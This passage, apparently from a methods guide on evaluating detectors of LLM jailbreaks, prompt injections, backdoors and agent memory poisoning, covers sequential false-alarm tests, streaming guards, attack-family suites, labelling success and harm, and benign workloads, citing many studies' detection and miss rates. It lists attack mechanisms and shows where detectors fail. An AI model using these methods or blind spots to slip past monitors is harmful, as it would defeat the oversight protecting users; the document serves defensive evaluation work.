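The evaluator can avoid the problem by letting the detector decide only once, at token L, as in the basic fixed-length test. The resulting FPR is easy to interpret, but the detector cannot raise an alarm before token L.

Another option is to let the detector check at every token and set the threshold using the highest score each benign response reaches within the window. If 5% of these maxima exceed the threshold, 5% of benign responses raise an alarm at some point. This works for any correlation between tokens, because the maxima already reflect it. Dang and colleagues used this method. The threshold is valid only for the window length used to set it, so one set on 32 tokens would give too many false alarms on 500.

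A sequential test controls false alarms without a fixed window. It is valid at any stopping time, meaning that the operator may stop after any token, even if the scores so far influence that choice. Many such tests use an e-process, a running measure of evidence E that is never negative and whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 while the response is benign. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

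P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the detector raises an alarm when E reaches 20. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with one coin and plays a game with no advantage. The gambler's chance of ever holding 20 coins is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts and whenever the gambler decides to leave.

In the idealized case, the natural e-process starts at 1 and multiplies by

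exp(0.1x − 0.005)

at each token, where x is the token's value. This factor shows how much more probable the value is in an attacked response than in a benign one. It averages exactly 1 on benign tokens. On attacked tokens the logarithm of E rises by 0.005 on average, and it has to reach log 20, which is about 3, so an alarm takes roughly 600 tokens on average.

The next table compares the rules for the idealized detector. The last two rows are approximations that treat the running total as a continuous path.

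| Rule | Detected by token 256 | Detected by token 512 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision at 256 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 5% |
| One decision at 512 | 0 | 0.73 | 5% |
| Running sum, threshold on the maximum over 512 tokens | 0.16 | 0.70 | 5% by token 512 |
| E-process, threshold 20 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 2.6% by token 512, at most 5% ever |

The threshold on the maximum lowers detection at token 512 by only three points and lets some alarms come earlier. This result depends on using a running sum, after subtracting the benign mean from each value. A running average would do much worse, because its first few values are the noisiest and would push up the threshold for the whole window. The e-process detects fewer attacks by token 512 because it is designed to leave part of its false alarm allowance for later tokens. That is a poor choice if every response stops at 512, but it may be worthwhile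 for responses with no known end.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on real data. Its simple monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score crosses a constant threshold, and controls false alarms over the whole sequence. The alternative, e-valuator, tested in two versions, estimates the distribution of the scores at every step and builds an e-process from the estimates. The monitors had to spot wrong solutions to mathematics problems and harmful replies in conversations, so the labels describe the outcome, not whether an attack was present.

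Neither approach was best on every task. One version of e-valuator detected the most failures in a set of multi-turn conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, while the simple threshold detected the most on FineHarm. The simple threshold raised its alarms earlier on every task, after about half of the solution in the mathematics experiment. However, the researchers averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor detected, so a monitor can look fast just because it misses the hard cases. The simple threshold's advantage is clearest on FineHarm, where it led on both detection and delay.

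The other version of e-valuator exceeded its false alarm limit at targets of 5% and 10% when it monitored solutions by Mistral-7B. This may be because Ville's inequality applies to a true e-process, and one built from estimated distributions is only an approximation. An evaluator who uses a sequential test still has to measure the test's FPR on separate benign responses.

Schirmer and colleagues point out that a constant threshold is strict at some tokens and lax at others if the typical score changes with position. They suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work.

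### What streaming guards report instead

Developers of guards that interrupt a response while the user is reading it usually report how early the alarm comes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, use three measures for a guard that checks the text at each sentence boundary:

- Detection@k is the share of unsafe responses that the guard flags within the first k sentences.
- The mean first detection sentence shows how early the first alarm comes.
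- The streaming false positive rate is the share of safe responses that the guard flags at any point.

On average over five benchmarks, the guard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, with a streaming false positive rate (FPR) of 7.41%. The FPR ranged from 4.49% on WildGuardTest to 15.20% on Safe-RLHF.

The streaming FPR can reveal a problem that a test on complete responses misses. On the researchers' own benchmark, StreamSafe, the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 95.3% on complete responses. But when it judged every prefix, it flagged 45.39% of the safe responses at some point. The version of Qwen3Guard built for streaming flagged 12.59%.

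Even this rate doesn't measure how long a false alarm lasts. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, the accumulated attention score flagged fewer benign responses than plain attention entropy, but its alarm was on for 1.23% of all benign steps, compared with 0.57% for entropy. This difference matters if the defence acts at every step while the alarm is on, but not if the first alarm ends the response.

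Li, Sheng and colleagues measure how early their monitor stops a response as a share of the response's length. It stopped harmful responses after 18% of the tokens on average, and it stopped more than 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of tokens. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% of a typical one is about 75 words. Operators can trade speed for accuracy by raising k, the number of flagged tokens the counting rule requires. As k grew, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

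These measures are harder to compare across datasets than a result at a fixed L, because a sentence can have five tokens or fifty, and 18% of a short answer is far less text than 18% of a long one. The SentGuard model also reads the user's request together with the response, so an alarm in the first sentence may be caused by the request rather than the output. Running the model on the request with an empty response would show how often this happens.

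Streaming measures suit a service that shows text immediately and cuts it off when the alarm sounds, because they show how much unsafe text users see and how many safe answers the guard interrupts. For these measures, the benign responses should run to their natural end and have lengths typical of the service. A service can also hold back each sentence until the guard has cleared it, as Yu and colleagues propose, so that if the alarm sounds at the second sentence, the user has seen only the first.

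A fixed-length test is better for comparing scores or finding out whether a score carries any signal at all.

### Choosing the lengths in advance

No single L is right for every detector, so an evaluator should choose several lengths before seeing any results and report the detection rate as a curve over them. Doubling the length each time, for example 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, is sensible because each step then multiplies the ideal separation by the same factor. If the detector can also score the prompt alone, the curve should start with that result. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, leaving it out would have made detections that were possible from the prompt alone appear to depend on the output.

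Every point on the curve should come from the same responses, those with at least as many tokens as the largest L. Otherwise short refusals drop out as L grows, and the curve reflects both the extra tokens and the change in which attacks remain. The evaluator also has to say whether each point has its own threshold, set on benign responses cut to that length, or whether one threshold covers the whole window. Only a curve with one threshold for the whole window is certain never to fall.

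If one length provides the main result, the evaluator also has to name it beforehand, because picking the best length afterwards inflates the result. Suppose the true detection rate is 50% at all six lengths and the test has 100 attacked responses. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the best of six independent measurements would average about 56%. Rates from the same responses are correlated, which makes the inflation smaller but doesn't remove it. To find the best L, the evaluator can compare lengths on a separate set of attacked and benign responses and then run the test once at the chosen length.

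## Choosing and labelling the attacks

A detector may catch nearly every attack of one kind and miss nearly every attack of another. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a 2024 benchmark of 18 defences, reports that performance varies greatly between styles of jailbreak. It attributes some failures to the narrow range of jailbreaks used to develop each defence. The detection rate in a fixed-length test therefore depends on which attacks the evaluator includes, and also on what counts as an attack.

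### Attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks made by the same method. A suite should include families that work by different mechanisms, such as:

- Optimized suffixes: a program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply when it follows a harmful request. The string is often unreadable.
- Rewriting by another model: an attacking model rephrases the request, reads the target's answer and tries again.
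- Persuasion: the prompt gives the model a reason to answer, for example by appealing to authority.
- Translation: the attacker puts the request into a language that the model's safety training barely covered.
- Decomposition: the attacker splits the request into parts that look harmless and has the model put them back together.
- Role-play templates: a reusable text asks the model to play a character without restrictions and leaves a slot for the request.
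- Injected instructions: indirect prompt injections hidden in documents, emails or web pages.

Testing backdoor triggers requires a model that someone has tampered with. The benign responses have to come from the same model, given inputs without the trigger.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested prompt-stage detectors on twelve jailbreak families, which cover every mechanism above except injected instructions. The families came from the public release of MTK, a detector that compares the model's internal state for a prompt with its states for known harmful and harmless prompts. Three of the twelve contain persuasive rewrites and differ only in which model wrote them, so an average over all twelve counts persuasion three times. Merging the three, or giving each mechanism equal weight, would avoid this.

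### Distinct requests

A jailbreak prompt usually combines a harmful request with a wrapper, such as a template or a suffix, and an attack suite needs variety in both.

Tehabsim and colleagues found that the MTK release's 500 prompts from one suffix attack, SAA, all carried the same underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes. A detector's result on them therefore shows only how it handles many suffixes on one topic. If the detector reacts to the topic, it may flag all 500 or none.

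A formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent prompts that n related ones are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per request and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts that share a request. If ρ is 0.1, then 500 prompts built on 100 requests are equivalent to about 357 independent prompts, and 500 built on one request are equivalent to about 10. With one request, the evaluator can't estimate ρ, because there is no second request to compare.

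The researchers built a replacement set, SAA-850, with 850 different requests. They took 520 from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI, two public collections of harmful requests, and combined each request with the released template and a released suffix. They did not optimize the suffixes again for the new requests, so some of these attacks may be weaker than the originals.

MTK's detection rate hardly changed. At a target false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, it was 11.4% on the original prompts and 11.2% on SAA-850 for Llama-2, and below 3% on both sets for Llama-3 and Vicuna. The low rates were therefore not specific to the one request, which the original 500 prompts could not have shown on their own. The AUROC changed more, falling from 0.918 to 0.851 on Llama-3 and from 0.850 to 0.745 on Vicuna.

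The researchers also ran the 850 requests without the suffixes. Detection rose to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so on these models the suffixes had prevented MTK from flagging some requests. A control like this takes little extra work and separates the effect of the wrapper from the effect of the request.

These results are for detecting attacks in prompts, but variety in the attacks matters at least as much when detectors read outputs, because a response that complies takes its topic and vocabulary from the request.

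A suite can also have many requests and few wrappers. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts. They added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector could not succeed by memorizing common phrases. But about 3,000 of the prompts use only 76 different wrappers. The formula above applies too, with m as the number of prompts per wrapper.

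Attack families are easier to compare when they all use the same requests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, wrote ten requests in each of six categories of harm and applied 11 jailbreak methods to all 60. Differences between methods therefore cannot come from one starting with easier topics, although a method may still change the topic as it rewrites a request.

### Number of examples per family

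For a detection rate p measured on n independent responses, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table shows the margin in percentage points.

| Attacked responses | Margin at a rate of 80% | Margin at a rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | ± 18 | ± 22 |
| 50 | ± 11 | ± 14 |
| 100 | ± 8 | ± 10 |
| 500 | ± 4 | ± 4 |

The families in the MTK release range from 19 to 500 prompts. With 19 prompts, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to nearly 100%. Comparing two families takes more data than measuring one. If their rates are 80% and 70%, the margin of error on the difference is 12 points with 100 responses in each family, too wide to show that the difference is real. With 500 responses in each, the margin is about 5 points.

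The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where a Wilson interval works better. For 100 detections out of 100, the Wilson interval is 96.3% to 100%.

These sizes count only the responses left after the short ones are excluded. If 60% of a family's attacks end in short refusals, the evaluator needs about 250 prompts to keep 100 responses. The evaluator can estimate how many prompts each family needs with a small pilot.

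### What counts as a positive

A positive can mean that the input contained an attack, that the attack succeeded, or that the output is harmful. These labels often disagree:

| Response | Attack present | Attack succeeded | Output harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a jailbreak | Yes | No | No |
| An injected instruction makes the model answer an ordinary question in cipher | Yes | Yes | No |
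| A jailbreak produces usable instructions for a crime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model answers a plainly worded harmful request | No | – | Yes |

The last row fits neither group in the test. Its input contains no jailbreak, but counting an alarm on it as a false positive would be misleading. Such requests are best kept as a separate control group.

Presence is the natural label for the main result because it needs no grader, but the labels should still be checked. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts that an earlier collection had labelled as jailbreaks and kept only 938. Many of the others were role-plays written for a single purpose, which are attacks but fell outside the study. The rest included harmful questions with no jailbreak, harmless prompts, and notes telling a human how to use a jailbreak.

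Automated rewriting can also remove the attack from a prompt. Huang and colleagues observed that methods which restate or repeatedly optimize a request may change its meaning, so that the model answers but doesn't fulfil the original harmful request. Evaluators should therefore read a sample of prompts from every family that a program generated.

### Successful and unsuccessful attacks

The ranking of two detectors can reverse depending on whether the labels record an attack's presence or its success. Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five ways of detecting indirect prompt injections from a model's internal signals in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They used 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and 1,000 benign inputs in the same format.

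An attack counted as successful only if the response visibly and materially followed the injected instruction. Quoting, translating or refusing the instruction did not count. A language model judged every response twice, and unclear or conflicting cases went to a separate review. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. The researchers computed one AUROC for the successful attacks and another for the unsuccessful ones, both against the same benign inputs.

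| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield is a linear classifier trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones, and the J-Lens detector checks the model's activations for concepts related to attacks. Both separated unsuccessful attacks from benign inputs better than successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction, separated successful attacks better on both models. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognize and therefore to reject, while a subtler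 one may leave less trace of recognition but influence the answer more.

The AUROC for all attacks together is an average of the two, weighted by the share s of attacks that succeed:

AUROC = s × AUROC(successful) + (1 − s) × AUROC(unsuccessful)

On Qwen, s was 0.4, and PIShield and Attention Tracker had almost the same overall AUROC, 0.793 and 0.794. If the AUROC for each group stayed the same and 80% of the attacks succeeded, PIShield would score 0.69 and Attention Tracker 0.90. If only 10% succeeded, PIShield would score 0.87 and Attention Tracker 0.72. When an evaluator reports only the overall AUROC, the ranking of the detectors therefore depends on how strong the attacks were.

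The successful and failed attacks may differ in more than their outcome. To get more successes, the researchers replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with strengthened versions that worked. These add a directive that presents the injected instruction as authoritative. On Gemma, 41% of the successful attacks contain this directive, and a detector could be reacting to it. On Qwen only 7% do, and the pattern is the same, so the directive is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers also warn that the groups may differ in wording, length, source and attack type.

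Four of the five detectors read the model before it generates anything, and J-Lens also uses signals from the response. The gap between successful and unsuccessful attacks could well be larger for detectors that read only the output, because a refusal and a compliant answer are very different texts.

Piet and colleagues report both rates for active monitoring, a detector that depends on the model's outputs. It first checks whether the response is harmful. If so, it replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time, and counts how many kinds of harm the model then produces. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts and 95.9% of those that produced a harmful output. Since it ignores every prompt with a harmless response, these figures imply that about 85% of the attempts produced harmful output and that most of the attempts it missed were failed attacks.

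### Judging success and harm

Labelling success and harm requires a judge, and jailbreak studies use very different ones. Huang and colleagues list several. Some studies search for refusal phrases and count any response without one as a success. Others ask a language model whether the response answers the request, breaks a provider's usage policy or is harmful.

To compare these judges, they collected GPT-4o mini's responses to their jailbreak prompts, removed those with obvious refusal phrases, and labelled 330 responses by hand. They counted a jailbreak as successful if the model understood the intent and gave a complete answer to the original question. The published figures imply that 73 of the 330 met this standard.

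| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| HarmBench, fine-tuned classifier | 80.3% | 53.5% | 84.9% |
| HarmBench, prompted language model | 79.7% | 52.7% | 80.8% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% |

Precision is the share of responses marked successful that really were, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge found. Accuracy is misleading here because most responses were failures. The judge that combined refusal phrases with Llama Guard found none of the 73 successes and still had an accuracy of 77.9%. JailbreakRadar made the opposite error and marked about 305 of the 330 responses as successes.

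Huang and colleagues' own judge, JailMeter, extracts the parts of a response that bear on the original question before deciding, and it was 97.3% accurate. They designed it around the definition of success they used for the hand labels, whereas the other judges were built for other definitions. The comparison therefore favours JailMeter, but it still shows how little the existing judges agree.

A poor judge can distort a detection rate badly. Suppose a detector flags 90% of truly successful attacks and 40% of failed ones, and the judge's precision is 53%. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, the measured rate for "successful" attacks is

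0.53 × 90% + 0.47 × 40% ≈ 67%

The detector looks much worse than it is, because nearly half of the group consists of failed attacks.

Harm is even harder to judge. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 outputs that the HarmBench judge had marked as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%, but even at 20%, most of the marked outputs would give an attacker little practical help. The researchers therefore describe their detection rates as shares of attack prompts detected and make no claim about harm prevented.

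That audit covered only outputs the judge marked as harmful, so it cannot show how many harmful outputs the judge missed. A fuller check randomly samples outputs from each attack family, including both those the judge marked as harmful and those it did not. Two people should label these outputs using a written definition fixed in advance, without seeing the judge's verdict or the detector's score.

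### A suite of backdoors, jailbreaks and injections

Min and colleagues tested their layerwise fingerprint detector, which works at the prompt stage, on all three kinds of attack with the same scoring method.

The backdoor part used 56 tampered models, one for each combination of four base models, two planted behaviours and seven ways of planting them. On average, the detector missed 0.9% of the inputs with a trigger on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% on Llama-3-8B. The Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B averages each include one tampered model on which the detector missed about 77% of these inputs. Without those two tampered models, the averages fall to 1.3% and 4.2%.

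Min and colleagues exclude these two models from their headline figures because, they argue, the planted behaviour also appeared on inputs without a trigger. This would make the inputs labelled clean an invalid comparison. Running each tampered model on clean inputs before the test would reveal the problem. The paper gives the averages with and without the two models.

For jailbreaks, the suite had 200 prompts with optimized suffixes, 50 "Do Anything Now" role-play prompts, 50 softer role-plays and a control group of 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak. For injections, it used 100 emails and 100 programming questions from the BIPIA benchmark. Each came in three versions: clean, with an injected text instruction, and with injected malicious code.

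The detector flagged every text injection on all four models, in both emails and programming questions. It also flagged all the code injected into emails. The table shows the results that varied between models.

| Model | Softer role-play | Harmful requests, no jailbreak | Code injected into programming questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 27% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 65% | 88% |
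| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 61% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92% | 100% |

Code payloads were easy to detect in emails but, for Llama-3, hard to detect in programming questions. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to code looking out of place in an email but not in a programming question. A suite with only emails would have given a detection rate of 100% and missed this weakness, so evaluators should put each type of payload into several kinds of document.

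The plain harmful requests serve as a control for interpreting the jailbreak results. On Llama-3, the detector flagged 27% of the plain requests and 62% of the softer role-plays, so the role-play added a good deal to the signal. On Qwen2.5-14B, it flagged 100% of the role-plays, but also 92% of the plain requests and 22% of the benign prompts, so the role-play result is only weak evidence that it recognizes the jailbreak itself.

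Matched versions of the same document make it possible to check for simple confounds, such as whether an injection raises the score just by lengthening the input. Among the text injections, longer additions went with smaller increases in the score, on every model and in both settings.

The perfect result on text injections may still be partly due to how conspicuous they were. In the paper's printed examples, a label introduces an instruction to the assistant. The label alone isn't enough to ensure detection, since on Llama-3 the detector missed one of the printed code injections with the same label.

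It is unclear how far these rates apply to outputs. An injection that makes the model answer in cipher changes the response from the first word, but one that adds a malicious line to an otherwise normal program may leave the first L tokens almost unchanged. An output-stage detector could miss the second kind at short lengths even if the model followed the instruction.

### How attacks change over time

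Attackers move on to new jailbreaks, so a suite of attacks goes out of date. Piet and colleagues measured the effect on a detector that reads only the prompt, using jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

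Retraining largely solved the problem. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and 94.5% in the last month. A version retrained weekly on its own predictions caught 99.7% over both periods, and a version retrained on correct labels also caught 99.7% over the whole period.

Part of this timeline is simulated. For most of the jailbreaks, the only data the researchers had were archived vote counts from a website where people shared jailbreaks. They sampled ten jailbreaks a day, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, so the speed of the change depends on how well votes reflect use. The dataset also leaves out multi-turn and machine-optimized attacks.

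New attack mechanisms reduced detection far more than nine months of gradual change did. The researchers tested the retrained detector on two families of machine-optimized attacks that were not in the dataset. It caught 12% of the attacks from GCG, which optimizes suffixes, and 9% of those from AutoDAN. Active monitoring caught 59% and 40%, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. This suggests that detectors that depend on outputs may become outdated more slowly, because a harmful answer can look much the same whichever attack produced it. However, active monitoring also sends new prompts to a model, so the result may not hold for a detector that only reads the response.

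Evaluators can allow for this by recording when each attack first appeared and reporting results separately for attacks older and newer than the detector's training data. Even an up-to-date suite does not measure how well the detector handles attackers who adapt to it. If the suite changes between two versions of a test, evaluators can rerun the old attacks with the new ones to see whether a lower detection rate comes from the detector or from the attacks.

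## Choosing the benign responses

A detector's false positive rate (FPR) depends on the benign inputs, just as its detection rate depends on the attacks. A published FPR is measured on one workload (one kind of benign use) and can be badly wrong for another.

Prompt Guard, a Meta classifier that looks for jailbreaks and injections in a model's input, is an extreme case. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR of 100% on harmless requests about sensitive topics. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 0% to 4% on long documents. The two teams may have used different versions or settings of Prompt Guard, so the workload may not explain the whole gap. But a reader of only one paper would badly misjudge how the detector behaves on the other workload.

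### Four kinds of benign workload

| Workload | Examples | What it tests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions | Dolly, Alpaca | False alarms on clear, ordinary requests | Tidier than what users type |
| Real user traffic | ToxicChat, WildChat | False alarms in everyday use | Contains some attacks |
| Hard benign prompts | XSTest, OR-Bench | Whether the detector reacts to sensitive words and topics | Much rarer in service than in the test |
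| Task workloads | Code review, long documents, agent sessions | False alarms in one particular product | Says little about other products |

Curated instructions are convenient, and a detector that fails on them is unlikely to be usable anywhere. Passing is weaker evidence that a detector is usable: when Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on Dolly, most of the detectors they tested exceeded their target false positive rate on real user traffic.

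A collection is also a poor test if the detector has already learned from it. MTK's 1,600 reference prompts, for example, include 300 from Dolly, 300 from Alpaca and 200 from OR-Bench. Tehabsim and colleagues removed the reference set's Dolly prompts from their test data, but the remaining Dolly prompts come from the same source and scored lower on MTK than real user prompts did. It is safer to include at least one collection that the detector's developers did not use.

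Hard benign prompts test whether a detector can tell, for example, a question about poisons in a detective novel from a request to poison someone. They also help test output-stage detectors because models sometimes refuse them by mistake. If the benign group contains no refusals, a detector that only recognizes refusals will appear to detect failed attacks.

Task workloads matter most for output-stage detectors, because a benign response may do what an attacker would have wanted. Liu and colleagues measured how often models reached the attacker's goal when there was no injection. GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes it reviewed and gave 2% of papers a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9. A detector that flagged every approval and every high rating would therefore have an FPR of 27% on code review and 2% on paper review.

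In agent sessions, only the tokens the model wrote should count towards the scoring length L. An agent's output comes in many short pieces, separated by search results, files and other tool output. Tool output appears in the same log, but it is input to the model.

### False alarms on long documents

LongPIBench covers four tasks in which a model reads a long document: reviewing a paper, screening a CV, summarizing an email thread and reviewing a code change. For each task, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 documents piece by piece. They then ran nine detectors on the clean documents and on versions with an injection that imitates a message from someone in authority, such as the conference organizers.

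The table shows the FPR for each task and the range of miss rates over the four tasks, all in percent.

| Detector | Papers | CVs | Emails | Code | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Known-answer detection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DataSentinel | 100 | 99 | 77 | 54 | 0–14 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75 | 41 | 95 | 73 | 0–5 |
| Attention Tracker | 43 | 35 | 43 | 23 | 0–21 |
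| Prompt Guard | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 37–98 |
| PIShield | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13–85 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Embedding-vector detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At the thresholds used, four of the nine detectors flagged either every response or none, so they provided no information about which responses were attacked. Two of these four have a false positive rate of 0% only because they never flagged anything.

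Which detector raises fewer false alarms also depends on the workload, so a ranking from one task may not hold on another. DataSentinel raised fewer than Prompt Guard 2 on emails and code, but more on papers and CVs.

With 100 documents per task, small differences in measured rates mean little. Even a measured FPR of 0% is compatible with a true FPR of up to 3.7%, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval. Synthetic documents could also have peculiarities that trigger a detector, but Liu and colleagues repeated the test on real documents and found the same pattern of very high FPRs or very high miss rates.

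All nine detectors classify the input, so these percentages don't apply to output-stage detectors. Results for output-stage detectors probably also depend on the workload, because a paper review and a reply to an email differ in wording, format and length.

### An agent detector without ordinary benign data

Some agents store facts in a long-term memory and look them up later. An attacker can plant a false rule there, for example that every report must also go to an outside "auditor". *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) presents a detector for such attacks that uses the order of operations in the agent's tool-call log and ignores their content. The model generates the tool calls as text, so this is an output-stage detector, although it scores whole sessions instead of the first L tokens.

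The detector separated successful attacks from unsuccessful ones with an AUROC of 0.99, but every session in that comparison had a poisoned memory. The first published false positive rate came from attacked sessions where the agent did not send the data out, so it did not measure how often the detector flags ordinary use.

Leong then ran 4,160 benign sessions with 13 models. The memory held only harmless facts, such as meeting times and deadlines, and the agent had to email a status update to its team. The detector flagged 41.2% of the sessions.

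The reason is simple. The detector flagged every benign session in which the agent read its memory before sending an email, and no others. An attack of this kind has to follow that sequence, but so does an agent that looks up a deadline and reports it to colleagues. The FPR therefore depended on how often the benign task made the agent consult its memory:

- With nothing stored in memory, the FPR was 0%. With one, three or five stored facts, it was between 52% and 58%.
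- When the instructions required the agent to check its memory, the FPR was 57.6%. When checking was optional, it was 24.7%.
- For models that habitually check their memory first, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, the FPR was 76% to 100%. For models that send without checking, such as GPT-4.1, it was 0%.

Even the figure for GPT-4.1 depended on the set-up. In these sessions, the agent had to name the exact entry it wanted to read. When Leong let it search the memory by meaning instead, GPT-4.1 searched before sending in 82.5% of benign sessions.

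Unfinished tasks can make an FPR misleadingly low, because an agent that never sends an email cannot trigger this detector. Leong ran another 200 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, which sent no emails, and including them lowers the overall FPR from 41.2% to 39.3%. In a related set of benign sessions, where agents shared documents, one FPR changed by a factor of about 44 between two collection dates, which Leong attributes to a change in how often the model completed the task. Evaluators should therefore report the completion rate of benign tasks next to the FPR.

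Leong tried to fix the detector by adding a check for recipients outside the organization, but this failed for a similar reason. The check separated attacks from the benign sessions perfectly, but every email in those benign sessions went to an internal address, so the recipient was a confound. In 200 new benign sessions, the task was to write to a client, vendor or auditor. The recipient check flagged all 129 external emails that the agents sent, and requiring both a memory read and an external recipient still flagged 58 of them, or 45%. After this result, Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to combine the detector with a recipient check.

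### Matched controls

The recipient confound would not have arisen if benign and attacked sessions had used the same mix of internal and external addresses. To build a matched control, the evaluator picks benign examples that share a property with the attacks, so that the detector cannot use that property to tell them apart.

Xin and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a benign one on the same topic. They merged five collections of test prompts, removed near-duplicates and arrived at 417 harmful prompts in ten categories. One harmful prompt asks for a tutorial on making a bomb and its counterpart asks how bomb technology has evolved, so a detector that reacts to the word "bomb" will flag both.

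The table shows the share of each group that six filters flagged. The harmful requests are plain, with no jailbreak around them.

| Filter | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, prompted as a judge | 99% | 14% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

Most of these filters can clearly do more than recognize a topic. The exact rates are less certain because the paper also reports counts that do not match them. For example, the counts for GradSafe give an FPR of about 2% instead of the reported 12%.

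Topic matching makes the benign set less realistic, because every benign prompt is close to a dangerous subject. An FPR of 14% on such prompts does not mean that the filter would flag 14% of ordinary conversations.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, chose benign prompts to match the perplexity of attacks. Their 1,012 attacks come from five methods that optimize a suffix, some of which aim for fluent text. They sorted the attacks from three of the fluent methods into 70 perplexity bins on a logarithmic scale, then drew 1,012 benign prompts in the same proportions across the bins. Half of the benign prompts came from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a set of varied instructions. They repeated the procedure for each of six models because the same text has a different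 perplexity under each.

They then checked the match by using average perplexity alone as the score. Its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models, so it no longer distinguished attacked from benign cases. The highest perplexity in any short stretch of the prompt still did, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.91. The paper's own detector, which accumulates rises in the model's uncertainty from token to token, reached 0.82 to 0.91.

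An overall AUROC near 0.5 can also hide differences between attack families, because unusually high perplexity in one family can cancel out unusually low perplexity in another. Evaluators should run the check for each family separately.

Perplexity matching gives the benign set as many odd-looking prompts as the attacks have, which may be more than ordinary traffic contains. The FPR on this set measures how often a detector raises false alarms when perplexity doesn't distinguish benign from attacked. It is a poor guide to how many false alarms a service would see.

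Both studies matched prompts, but that does not make the responses match, because a failed attack produces a refusal while its benign counterpart produces a full answer. An evaluator testing outputs has to measure the property on the first L tokens of each response and confirm that the property alone cannot separate attacked from benign responses.

Benign responses can also be matched too closely. If an attack works by making the model write in an unusual way, matching on the perplexity of the responses would remove part of the signal that the detector is supposed to find. It is therefore better to report results on both matched and unmatched benign responses.

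Paraphrasing a benign prompt provides another kind of control because it changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Rewording can change which prompts a detector flags without changing the overall FPR. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 benign prompts, and after rewording it again flags 50, but only 20 of them are the same. The FPR is 5% both times, yet the result has changed for 60 prompts. For an output-stage detector, some of these changes come from random sampling, since the model writes a different response on every run. Running the original prompts twice shows how many changes to expect without rewording.

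### Attacks and errors in the benign data

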